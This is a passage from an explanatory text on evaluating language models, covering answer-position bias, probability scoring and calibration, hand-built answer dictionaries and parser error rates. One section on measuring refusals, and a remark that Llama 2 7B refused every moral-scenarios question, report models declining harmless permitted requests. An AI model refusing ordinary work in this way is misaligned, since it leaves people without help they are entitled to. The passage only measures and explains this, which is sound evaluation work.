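The average of the last four columns is within about one point of the original accuracy for every model in the table. For GPT-3.5, both are 67.2%. When the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model gains on the questions where the letter it favors is correct and loses on the others. Overall accuracy therefore does not reveal the preference, and neither does a test that only shuffles the options.

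In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling the answer options changed average accuracy by less than one point for DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 7B. Such a small change in the average is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the two models ignore position.

### Is it the letter or the position?

Option A normally comes first, so a model that prefers A could be favoring either the letter or the first position. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two. They calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of those accuracies as their measure of bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. Scrambling the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, left it almost unchanged at 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the option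 reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that the bias came mainly from the letters.

Replacing the letters with other symbols helped less than removing them. The bias fell to 3.8 with the numbers 1 to 4 but rose to 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with letters in parentheses. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order did not reduce it (6.1).

The experiment is not conclusive for all models. Removing the letters also changed the scoring, because the researchers then had to compare full texts. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still showed a pronounced bias without letters, and in Llama 2 70B the bias increased slightly on MMLU. Position also seems to matter more in long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked from as many as 160 candidates and favored the early ones, even when the researchers reversed the numbering.

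### Two parts of option bias

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give a more exact description. Suppose an evaluator asks every four-option question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once at every letter. If the model always picks the same option, its four answers fall on A, B, C and D once each. If it always picks A, all four fall on A and its chosen option changes every time. Only questions with changing answers can make the overall distribution of letters uneven. This gives an exact equation:

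unevenness of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions where the chosen option changes between rotations, and the positional skew is the same standard deviation calculated for those questions alone. A model that often changes its answer but only slightly favors certain letters (flip rate 0.40, skew 0.05) has the same unevenness, 0.02, as one that rarely changes its answer but strongly favors certain letters when it does (flip rate 0.10, skew 0.20).

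Ok and colleagues measured both parts in 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks. More accurate models flipped much less often (correlation −0.95), and flips were most common when the top two options had similar probabilities. The skew mostly reflected the models' bias toward certain letters.

They then compared two corrections. PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, estimates the model's preference for each letter by rearranging the options on about 5% of the questions. It then divides the letter probabilities on the remaining questions by that estimate. The other correction runs each question with the options in the given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the highest product.

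Without correction, moving all the correct answers from one letter to another could change accuracy by 16.7 points on average. PriDe reduced this change to 9.6 points and the reversal method reduced it to 8.2. PriDe hardly affected the flip rate, while the reversal method removed about a third of the flips. The reversal method also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but some of the answers that stopped flipping were wrong, and the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer rose by 6.2 points.

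### Option order in recent models

Stronger models are less sensitive to option order. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* also shuffled its answer options, and the result changed from right to wrong or the reverse on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions for the leading models and on 25% to 30% for the small ones. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which the study attributes to randomness rather than to position.

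Some position bias remains even in the strongest models. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) asked models to choose among candidate answers to questions about videos. Phi-3.5, a small model, chose the first of six options 4.25 points too often and the last option 7.51 points too rarely. GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly overuse the first option, but it and other leading models still chose the last option too rarely.

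An evaluator can avoid lists of options by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tried this with a commercial model called Jev. The scores no longer depended on which other options were available, but accuracy was 0.785, compared with 0.854 when the model saw the options together. Comparing the options seems to help the model.

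### Scoring labels of several tokens

Letters are convenient for token-probability scoring because each is usually a single token, while label words may need several. Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, used labels of three to five tokens to classify sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. Their program scores each label by adding up or averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens. It then converts the five scores into confidences that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

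The program first has to add the label to the prompt and split the whole text into tokens. This can go wrong because a tokenizer may split the end of the prompt differently once a label follows it. An early version of Rasmussen and Qin's program could leave out a label's first token for this reason. They had used that version to select their two main templates, and they treat the absolute scores with those templates as exploratory.

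### Synonyms that compete for probability

Token-probability scoring measures the probability of an exact string, but the evaluator wants to know which answer the model favors, however it is worded. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Bathtub" is not an option, but it is a more natural answer than any of these, so it takes up much of the probability and leaves little for "whirlpool bath". "Puddle" can then win because it is a more common word.

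A language model can assign very different probabilities to near-identical answers. When continuing "The bar closed because", GPT-3 assigned a log-probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" and about −20 to "it was 3:30 AM". The first is therefore around 55 times as probable, although both explanations are equally sensible.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the label's probability in a neutral context:

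score(label) = P(label | item) / P(label | neutral context)

The neutral context is usually the end of the prompt without the item, such as the word "because" on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that "puddle" has a probability of 0.001 after the bath question and 0.0001 after a neutral phrase, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.0002 and 0.000001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but "whirlpool bath" gets the higher corrected score because the question makes it 200 times as likely, compared with 10 times for "puddle".

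With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 63.6% to 71.4% on SST2 film reviews. It made almost no difference on AG News (75.4% before and 74.7% after). On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, it scored 53.5%, below the 77.2% from averaging log-probabilities. The researchers suggest that many wrong endings in HellaSwag sound strange even without the passage, so a method that discounts how natural an ending sounds discards useful information.

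To test whether competition was the cause, they reversed the questions in COPA, a dataset of causes and effects. They compared how probable each explanation made the same final sentence, instead of comparing the probabilities of the two explanations. Since only one sentence was scored, different wordings could not compete for probability. The paper reports that plain probabilities did better on this version, but only four of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models improved. One stayed the same and three did slightly worse, including the largest. The correction clearly helped on many datasets, but this experiment is weaker evidence that competition was the reason.

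A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), identified cases where competition from strings outside the label set cannot change the predicted label. This holds when the total probability of those strings is smaller than the gap between the top two labels, because the runner-up would still lose if all of it were added to its score. The invented film review from earlier, with 0.46 for "positive", 0.31 for "negative" and 0.23 for everything else, does not meet this condition. If the whole 0.23 belonged to synonyms of "negative", that category would have 0.54 and win. Prompts that never state the task are far from meeting the condition, since they leave the labels with tiny probabilities.

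### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues developed a similar correction for prompts with demonstrations, which also bias the model toward certain labels. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were common in the demonstrations or appeared near the end. When the demonstrations were three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, it labeled nearly 90% of the test items negative. For one set of four reviews, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on their order.

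Their method, contextual calibration, keeps the entire prompt but replaces the test item with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give each label the same probability. Suppose it gives positive 0.7 and negative 0.3 instead. A real review then gets 0.6 for positive and 0.4 for negative. Without correction, the program would choose positive. Dividing each probability by its value for the empty input gives

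positive: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86
negative: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33

Normalized to add up to 1, the scores are 0.39 for positive and 0.61 for negative, which reverses the decision. The review had been labeled positive only because the prompt favored that label for any input, and its probability of being positive was lower than that of an empty input. With two labels, the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

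Moving the decision threshold can be enough to correct for a bad prompt. With one of Zhao and colleagues' film-review prompts, GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews positive. Raising the threshold for a positive label from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, so the model had ranked the reviews well but the prompt had shifted its probabilities. Contextual calibration, which corrects for such shifts, raised average accuracy across their datasets by up to 30 points.

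The method depends on the empty input being neutral, which is not always true. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of entailment tasks, where the model decides whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", the model has good reason to answer that one follows from the other, because they are identical. Dividing by that result would introduce a bias against entailment. Batch calibration estimates the preference from real test items instead, but Seleznyov and colleagues found that it can fail when one category is much more common than the rest.

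Calibration can mean removing a model's preference for certain labels or matching its confidence to its accuracy. A model with no such preference can still be overconfident.

### First tokens and written answers

All these corrections assume that the probability of a label tells us what the model would answer. *My Answer is C* measured how often the most probable first letter differed from the written choice in six instruction-tuned models. The prompt for MMLU asked for a single letter:

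| Model | Share of questions where the two disagree | Accuracy from written answers | Accuracy from first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Mixtral, the two methods had almost the same accuracy but disagreed on one question in eleven, so similar accuracy does not show that the methods give the same answers.

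The mismatch arises partly because a chat model may begin with "Sure" or another polite phrase. The option letters then share the remaining probability, and their ranking at that point may be only weakly related to the model's eventual answer. Refusals also cause mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, but first-token scoring still recorded a letter as its answer to each one.

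Disagreement was even higher on survey questions about public issues, reaching 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. A stricter instruction to start with a letter usually reduced disagreement, but a sample answer in the prompt often increased it. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B gave C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

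In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the survey options. Part of that stability may come from refusals, because the study counted refusal as a separate choice, so a model that refused a question in every order was counted as consistent. In a follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers were again more stable when the researchers altered the prompts, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its written answers, where the two methods were similarly stable.

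These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and disagreement was already much lower in the larger ones. Evaluators should not apply these rates to current models, but they can easily repeat the check if they have access to both a model's probabilities and its text.

### Scoring rules in recent work

Scoring rules can also change how well a model's confidence appears to match its accuracy, while barely changing the accuracy itself. Rasmussen and Qin compared adding the log-probabilities of a label's tokens with averaging them. They tested BioMistral, which was trained further on biomedical papers, and Mistral-Instruct, a general instruction-tuned model. Both have 7 billion parameters. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Across two templates and three levels of numerical precision, the mean error was about 0.10 for BioMistral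 and 0.24 for Mistral-Instruct when the log-probabilities were summed. When they were averaged, it was about 0.29 for BioMistral and 0.10 for Mistral-Instruct, so the ranking reversed. Neither model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 points.

For example, if one label has three tokens and a summed log-probability of −0.6, and another has five tokens and −3.0, converting the sums to confidence gives the first label 92%. Converting the per-token averages, −0.2 and −0.6, gives it only 60%. The first label ranks first either way, but averaging brings the scores closer together. This helps a model that was overconfident and hurts one whose confidence was about right, which is probably what happened with Mistral-Instruct and BioMistral.

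The general base model in the same study, however, lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy when Rasmussen and Qin switched from sums to averages. They also ran Mistral-Instruct without its usual chat format, which may have affected its confidence. Their results show that a comparison of confidence means little unless the reader knows which rule was used, but they don't establish which rule is better.

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, object more fundamentally to both rules because the score may depend more on the answer options than on the question. They propose Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, a measure meant to isolate how much the question itself changes an option's probability. In their experiments, summed and averaged log-probabilities were both vulnerable to superficial features of the options, while the new score stayed stable when they modified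 the options.

Shuffling the answer options does not stop models from recognizing the correct one without seeing the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the answer options of 400 legal questions without the questions, and placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. The models' average scores over the four positions stayed within 0.022 of their scores with the original order. The cues that made correct options recognizable were therefore in their text, which shuffling does not change.

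## How does an answer dictionary work, and why is it built by hand?

An answer dictionary is a list that pairs words and phrases with labels, for example "fine" with ethical and "wrong" with unethical. Evaluators need one when models answer in their own words. A parser that searches only for the label words "ethical" and "unethical" would return no label for "That's fine", although it means ethical. Besides the list, the parser needs rules for cleaning up the text, searching it, and handling answers that match several entries or none.

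### From raw text to a label

Most parsers start by cleaning up the text, as the film-review parser did with capital letters and punctuation. The exact-match function in NeMo Evaluator, a testing library from NVIDIA, also removes articles such as "the". But a rule that deletes articles could also delete the answer "A" to a multiple-choice question, and a rule that deletes apostrophes turns "isn't" into "isnt", which a later step may not recognize as a negation.

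After cleaning the answer, the parser can compare the whole answer with each dictionary entry. This is the safest test because a matching entry accounts for everything in the answer, but every wording needs its own entry. "OK", "okay", "it's ok" and "it is okay" need four entries unless another rule merges them, so lists of synonyms grow quickly.

In LM Evaluation Harness, which the research group EleutherAI maintains, evaluators build a parser by listing its steps in a configuration file. The steps described in lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* include extracting text with a regular expression, changing text to lower case, and "map", which takes a dictionary as its argument. The code runs the steps in sequence and passes each step's output to the next, so their order matters. If the lower-case step comes first, a regular expression for a capital letter from A to D will never find a match.

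A regular expression, a formal text pattern, lets the parser search inside a longer answer. The harness documentation gives the example of "The answer is" followed by a number. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.evals.answer_parsing* (2025) has 42 patterns for the word "answer" and its equivalents in other languages. Eight are in Arabic, and one exists only to handle an invisible character in Korean text. Other functions remove formatting marks that could prevent a match, and convert Arabic, Bengali and full-width Japanese option letters to A, B, C or D.

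These patterns accept a letter even when it only begins a word. The code looks for any letter from A to D after "Answer:", so it would read "Answer: Cannot be determined" as option C. The NeMo Evaluator documentation suggests a similar pattern for questions with ten options, A to J, which would read "Answer: I don't know" as option I. Requiring the letter to stand alone would fix the first error but not the second, because "I" is a word by itself.

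Several entries may match the same answer, so the parser needs an order of precedence. Multiple-choice parsers often try specific phrases first, such as "The correct answer is B", and accept a lone capital letter only if none of the phrases match. The parser can then record "A reasonable person would choose C" as option A. Other parsers use the longest matching entry or the last match in the text, or return no label if the matches give different labels.

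Inspect applies the same idea to whole scoring methods. Its cascade() function, documented in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, can first run a text search, which takes little compute, and use a language model only if the search does not mark the answer correct. According to the documentation, this works only if the early stages never accept a wrong answer, because no later stage checks an accepted answer.

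The last part of the parser is the fallback, which applies when nothing matches. Inspect marks the item incorrect and logs a reason. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives separate reasons for an unreadable format, an empty output and a refusal, if the scorer can detect one. Some parsers instead assign a default label, such as "negative", to every unmatched answer. This is riskier because unreadable answers then look like ordinary ones in the results.

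### Ten answers and three ways to search

Substring search, the method behind Inspect's includes() scorer, is the loosest kind of match because it finds an entry even inside another word. If the correct label is "ethical", for example, includes() counts the output "Unethical" as correct. Its source code, printed in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, also ignores capitalization by default.

includes() never marks the answer "Ethical" correct when the label is "unethical", since "ethical" does not contain "unethical". But "unethical" does contain "ethical", so a model that answered "Unethical" to every question would score 100%, whatever the correct labels were. Inspect's match() would give the same result by default, because it checks whether the output ends with the label, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. Both scorers work well for answers such as "Paris", but they are unsuitable for a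 label set in which one label contains the other.

A dictionary can run into the same problem. In an invented example, a model judges ten actions, and the parser's dictionary maps "ethical", "fine" and "good" to the label ethical, and "unethical", "wrong" and "bad" to the label unethical. The parser converts the output to lower case, removes punctuation, and tries the entries in that order. It returns the label of the first entry it finds, or no label if it finds none.

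The table compares three versions of the parser with a human reader. One searches for substrings, and another accepts only whole words. The third also accepts only whole words, but reverses the label if "not" is one of the two words before the entry. Disagreements with the human reader are in bold.

| Output | Human reader | Substring | Whole word | Whole word with negation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
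| "Ethical." | ethical | ethical | ethical | ethical |
| "Unethical." | unethical | **ethical** | unethical | unethical |
| "Not ethical." | unethical | **ethical** | **ethical** | unethical |
| "Not wrong." | ethical | **unethical** | **unethical** | ethical |
| "That would be rude." | unethical | **no label** | **no label** | **no label** |
| "It depends." | no label | no label | no label | no label |
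| "It's fine." | ethical | ethical | ethical | ethical |
| "Clearly wrong." | unethical | unethical | unethical | unethical |
| "Not just wrong but cruel." | unethical | unethical | unethical | **ethical** |
| "I see nothing wrong with it." | ethical | **unethical** | **unethical** | **unethical** |

Substring search agrees with the human reader on five of the ten outputs, whole-word matching on six and the negation rule on seven. If the model was right every time it took a position, and "It depends" counts as an error, its accuracy would be 0.9 according to the reader, but 0.4 with substring search, 0.5 with whole-word matching and 0.6 with the negation rule. Real outputs would usually be easier to parse than these, especially if the prompt asked for one word.

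Whole-word search parses "Unethical." correctly because it requires a word boundary on both sides of the entry. Substring search would also have parsed it correctly if it had tried the longest entries first. Neither change handles every spelling. A hyphen counts as a word boundary, so "un-ethical" would still match "ethical" if the parser had not removed the hyphen first.

The negation rule corrects the labels of two outputs and makes another incorrect. It looks back more than one word to handle "not really wrong", so it also misreads "not just wrong". It misses "nothing wrong", which doesn't contain the word "not". An evaluator could add "nothing wrong" as an entry that takes precedence over "wrong", make an exception for "not just", and add "rude". The parser would then match the reader's labels on all ten outputs, but the next batch might include "I wouldn't call it wrong" or "hardly ethical",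 and the new rules would misread both.

### Delphi's thousand judgments

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, faced this problem on a much larger scale. They trained Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter language model, to predict how people would judge everyday actions. For a situation such as ignoring a friend's phone call, Delphi gives a category and a short written judgment, such as "It's rude". The category is positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual).

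The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained about 1.7 million examples. Most came from a collection of rules of thumb that paid online workers had written in their own words, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5 a.m. The same disapproval could therefore appear as "It's wrong", "You shouldn't" or "It's irresponsible". If the data had "You shouldn't" and a model answered "It's wrong", an exact comparison would mark the answer as a mistake, even though most people would think the two agree.

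To avoid this, the researchers mapped about 1,000 of the written judgments to either positive or negative, which covered about 98% of those in the data. An earlier version of the paper gives slightly lower figures, about 950 judgments and 97%, and states that the mapping was done by hand. A model's answer then counted as correct if it and the judgment in the data were both positive or both negative, so "It's good" and "You should" were interchangeable.

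A thousand phrases can cover so much partly because people reuse a small stock of expressions, and partly because of how the data was assembled. For about a sixth of the examples that describe a situation for Delphi to judge, the researchers had only a category and derived the wording of the answer from it, in many cases by drawing from a handwritten list.

Another part of the test needed a more complicated rule because the model had to agree or disagree with a statement. For example, Delphi answered "No, it's okay" to "It's wrong to want your own space sometimes". A search for positive and negative words would find one of each in that answer, so Jiang and colleagues split the answer into its "yes" or "no" and the judgment that follows. An answer counted as correct only if it had the same "yes" or "no" as the one in the data and both judgments were positive or both were negative. "No, it's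 fine" would match "No, it's okay", but "Yes, it's okay" would not.

### What two labels leave out

Reducing every judgment to positive or negative discards most of what the words expressed. Delphi's answer for mixing bleach with ammonia was "dangerous". The answer "rude" would have received the same credit, since both words are negative. According to the paper, the written judgments can convey finer distinctions, such as whether something is forbidden or merely impolite, but the automatic score does not measure whether a model gets these right.

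The two-way scheme also has no discretionary category. The researchers merged that category with the positive one, arguing that the boundary between them is unclear. Eating apples, for example, is good but hardly a moral achievement, and Delphi called it discretionary. Merging the categories raised Delphi's accuracy from 80.4% to 93.5% on the separate category scores, which do not depend on the dictionary. About two-thirds of Delphi's errors had therefore been confusions between positive and discretionary. For GPT-3 with 30 demonstrations, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 68.9%.

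Merging the categories makes sense for testing whether a model can recognize wrongdoing. It would be a poor choice for studying whether models moralize too much, because "It's good" and "It's okay" would count as the same answer.

Jiang and colleagues also asked people to judge the written answers. Three online workers assessed whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. The table compares these results with the dictionary's, in percent:

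| | Situations, dictionary | Situations, people | Statements, dictionary | Statements, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 94.6 | 91.2 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
| GPT-3, 30 demonstrations | 78.8 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3, 3 demonstrations | 69.5 | 77.2 | 56.2 | 73.1 |

Scoring with the dictionary favored Delphi. On situations, Delphi led GPT-3 with 30 demonstrations by 15.8 points when answers were scored with the dictionary and by 7.3 when people scored them. This may be because the dictionary's 98% coverage refers to phrases in the dataset, which Delphi had learned to write. GPT-3's prompt contained at most 30 of those phrases, so it was more likely to use others.

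But the two scores also measure different things. The dictionary score depends on whether an answer matches one recorded judgment, and a plausible answer may not match. Delphi had been trained to reproduce such judgments, which would raise its dictionary score even if the dictionary had no errors. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from missing entries.

### The case for building it by hand

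A person has to decide whether "It's understandable" expresses approval, because the answer depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure and can't be looked up in a thesaurus. Jiang and colleagues counted discretionary judgments as positive, so they would presumably label the phrase positive, but it would not count as positive in a study of moral praise.

Building the dictionary by hand is also quick, since a person who spends ten seconds on each entry could label 1,000 phrases in under three hours. The dictionary can then score a model's answers to all of the nearly 100,000 situations in Delphi's validation set, and it can do the same for every later model with almost no extra work. The human evaluation covered a sample of 1,000 examples, needed three people for each, and had to start again with every model.

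A dictionary also gives the same result every time, and outsiders can check its rules. In the NVIDIA code, for example, the pattern for Arabic option letters accepts all 13 characters from the first of the four letters to the last in Unicode order. One of these is the plain form of the letter alif, which many people type instead of the form with a small mark above it, but the code converts only the marked form to A. A model that wrote option A with a plain alif would probably be marked wrong. Anyone who reads the code can find this problem and fix it with one more line.

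The main alternative is a second language model that reads the answers. It can interpret answers such as "I see nothing wrong with it", but it can make mistakes that no one can trace to a particular rule. Its output also needs parsing. Inspect's model-based scorers prompt the grading model to finish with a verdict such as "GRADE: C", for correct, then extract the letter with a regular expression. If there is no match, they leave the item unscored. Still, one grading model's output format is easier to control than the formats of all the models under test.

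### Where handmade lists go wrong

Missing synonyms are the most obvious problem, and an evaluator can find many of them by reading the unparsed outputs. Ambiguous words are harder to notice because the parser still returns a label. "It's expected" can mean that something is normal or that it is a duty, but a dictionary has to assign the phrase to one label regardless of context. GPT-3 used it to describe feeling anxious when one has anxiety, where it means normal, and not going to church after promising someone to be there, where neither meaning fits well.

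New languages often need new rules as well as new words. In Chinese, "ethical" is 道德 and "unethical" is 不道德, so a search for the first also matches the second, as in English. A standard word-boundary rule does not solve this, because Chinese has no spaces between words and the rule would miss 道德 in the middle of a sentence. Searching for the longer entry first would work. Even NVIDIA's list of 42 patterns has none in Cyrillic script, so it would not match an answer introduced by the Russian word for "answer".

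Evaluators usually write an answer dictionary after reading outputs from the models they already have, so its entries match the way those models phrase their answers. A later model that phrases its answers differently gets more unparsed outputs and a lower score. The evaluator may then add entries for the new model, but this makes its score hard to compare with older ones unless the evaluator also re-parses the old outputs with the updated dictionary.

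Published scores sometimes include such changes. OpenAI lists results for dozens of models in *simple-evals*, a small testing library that it stopped updating for new models in July 2025. According to a footnote, the column for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, includes "an answer regex tweak". Fixing a parser is reasonable, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the footnote what changed or how much difference it made.

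One safeguard is to build the dictionary from one set of outputs and check it against human labels on a second set, with outputs from several models in each. Another is to keep the raw outputs and run two parsers on them. The evaluation harness supports this and reports a separate score for each parser without rerunning the model.

Parser names can be misleading, however. In one example from the harness documentation, the "strict" parser extracts a number and compares it with the correct answer, while the "flexible" parser compares the entire output, ignoring only capitalization. If the correct answer is 42 and the model outputs "The answer is 42", the strict parser would accept the output and the flexible parser would mark it wrong.

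### When refusal is the category

Some evaluations measure refusal itself, for example how often a model declines dangerous requests, or harmless ones it should have answered. The labels are then "refused" and "complied", and a common parser checks each output against a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", and counts it as a refusal if it contains any of them.

Such a list usually has entries only for refusals, and every other output counts as compliance, so no output is ever unparsed. If a phrase is missing, a refusal is counted as compliance and nothing in the results shows the error, whereas a missing synonym in the ethics example produced "no label", which an evaluator could look up. For example, a model that writes "That would be dangerous, so let's talk about something else" has refused without using any of the three phrases. Even an apostrophe can cause this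 error, because an exact search for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe will miss the same words with a curly one.

The opposite error happens when a helpful answer contains a phrase from the list. For example, "I'm sorry to hear that. Here is how to get a refund" is not a refusal. Some answers are hard even for people to classify, such as one that begins "I cannot recommend this" and then gives full instructions. Searching only the first sentence would avoid some false alarms, but it would misread that answer and miss refusals that follow a polite introduction.

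Both errors affect the final figure:

measured refusal rate = r × h + (1 − r) × f

where r is the true refusal rate, h is the share of refusals that the list catches, and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models each refuse 10% of requests, and the list wrongly flags 5% of the other answers from both. If it catches 80% of one model's refusals, that model's measured rate is 12.5%. If the other model phrases its refusals differently and the list catches only 40% of them, its measured rate is 8.5%. The second model seems more willing to help, although both refuse equally often. To detect this, an evaluator has to label a sample of outputs from each model by hand, including outputs that contain no phrase from the list.

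## How often do parsers misread answers, and which way does the error push?

A parser lowers a model's measured accuracy when it marks right answers wrong, and raises it when it marks wrong answers right. Let a be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of items for which a careful human reader would find the correct label in the output. Let m be the share of those right answers that the parser marks wrong, and f the share of all other answers that it marks right. As with the measured refusal rate, the score adds up the contributions of the two groups:

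measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

For example, if a is 0.80, m is 0.10 and f is 0.02, the measured accuracy is 0.720 + 0.004 = 0.724. The parser has cost the model 7.6 points. Subtracting a from both sides gives the bias:

bias = (1 − a)f − am

The two kinds of error cancel only if am = (1 − a)f. In the example, am is 0.08 and 1 − a is 0.20, so f would have to be 0.40. This means the parser would have to mark 40% of wrong answers as correct to offset missing 10% of the correct ones.

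The bias also depends on how good the model is. This is what a parser with the same m and f does to models of different accuracy:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.108 | +0.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.460 | −4.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.724 | −7.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.856 | −9.4 |

The parser slightly flatters the weakest model and takes the most from the strongest, which has more right answers to lose.

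In most tasks f, the rate at which wrong answers are marked correct, is likely to be smaller than m, the rate at which correct answers are marked wrong. If unparsed outputs count as errors, they can only add to m. A wrong answer gains credit only if the parser misreads it as the correct label. With four labels and random misreading, this happens in one out of three misreadings of a wrong answer. With two labels it happens every time, because the only other label is the correct one. A parser that ignores "not" in "Not wrong" can therefore raise a model's measured accuracy as well as lower it.

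If a two-label parser returns a label for every output but reverses a fixed share of the labels, m and f are equal, and the measured accuracy moves toward 50%. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) uses the same algebra to estimate how errors in machine-made correctness labels affect its results. If 5% of labels are reversed, a true accuracy of 0.80 is measured as 0.77.

### Do the errors cancel?

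Researchers sometimes assume that parsing errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) scored small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a parser that takes the last number in the output as the answer. They acknowledge that this produces errors in both directions, but write that the effects "tend to cancel out over large-scale evaluation". They give no error rates to support this.

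The formula implies that the errors cancel only if f/m = a/(1 − a). If they did cancel, the measured accuracies would equal the true ones, so we can use the published figures for a. Without the new method, these ranged from 8.5% for SmolLM2-360M to 77.9% for Phi-4-mini, which would require f/m to be 0.09 and 3.5 respectively. For Phi-4-mini, the parser would have to be 3.5 times as likely to credit a wrong answer as to miss a right one. That seems implausible for problems whose answer can be almost any number, since a stray number at the end of a wrong solution will rarely be the correct one.

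A larger test does not help either. It reduces random variation in the score, but m and f stay the same.

Belitsky and colleagues mainly wanted to compare each model with and without their method. That comparison requires m and f to be the same in both conditions, but the errors don't need to cancel. However, the method made outputs longer, from an average of 156 tokens to 297 for Llama 3.1 8B, which could change how often the last number is the answer. That model scored 76.3% on GSM8K without the method and 75.8% with it. A rise in m of less than one percentage point could produce the whole difference.

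### Error rates in practice

In the broadest recent check, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave 36 open models 15 tasks and asked the models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They then compared scores from regular expressions with scores from a language model judge, which had agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 outputs.

They give detailed results for 13 models on three groups of tasks, which makes 39 comparisons. The regular expressions gave a lower score than the judge in 37 of them, and the two exceptions were overestimates of 0.3 points or less. Some of the results for multiple-choice questions were:

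| Model | Error in measured accuracy, in points | From unparsed outputs | From mismatches after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |

A mismatch means that the parser extracted text that did not equal the correct answer. The pattern captures everything after "Final answer:" up to the end of the line, so if a model wrote "Final answer: B) Paris", the parser would extract "B) Paris", and an exact comparison with "B" would fail. This may explain many of the mismatches.

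The table also shows that a low parse failure rate does not mean a parser is accurate. Qwen 3 32B lost half a point to unparsed outputs and 23 points to mismatches, which lowered its average rank among the 36 models by about 18 places. An evaluator could not have predicted this loss from the model's size, since Qwen 3 4B lost only 3.2 points.

Other checks found very few errors. *Macaron* (2026), a multilingual reasoning benchmark, lists how often an output contained the correct answer but lost credit because extraction failed. The highest rate was 1.27%, for Llama 3.1 8B, and the rate was 0.00% for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This is good evidence that the parser did not lower those recent models' scores, but the list does not cover wrong answers that gained credit.

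*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) measures parser errors in both directions. The researchers read 500 responses by hand and found that their parser had successfully extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. The parser looks first for a boxed answer, a common convention in mathematics, and tries other patterns only if there is none. The false positive estimate is rough because it rests on only four or five cases.

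### From 0% to 76%

At the other extreme, a parser can miss every answer. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to read entries from computer security logs and name the type of threat and its severity. They then ran two parsers on the same 50 outputs:

| | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|
| Threat type, accuracy | 0% | 76% |
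| Severity, accuracy | 58% | 58% |

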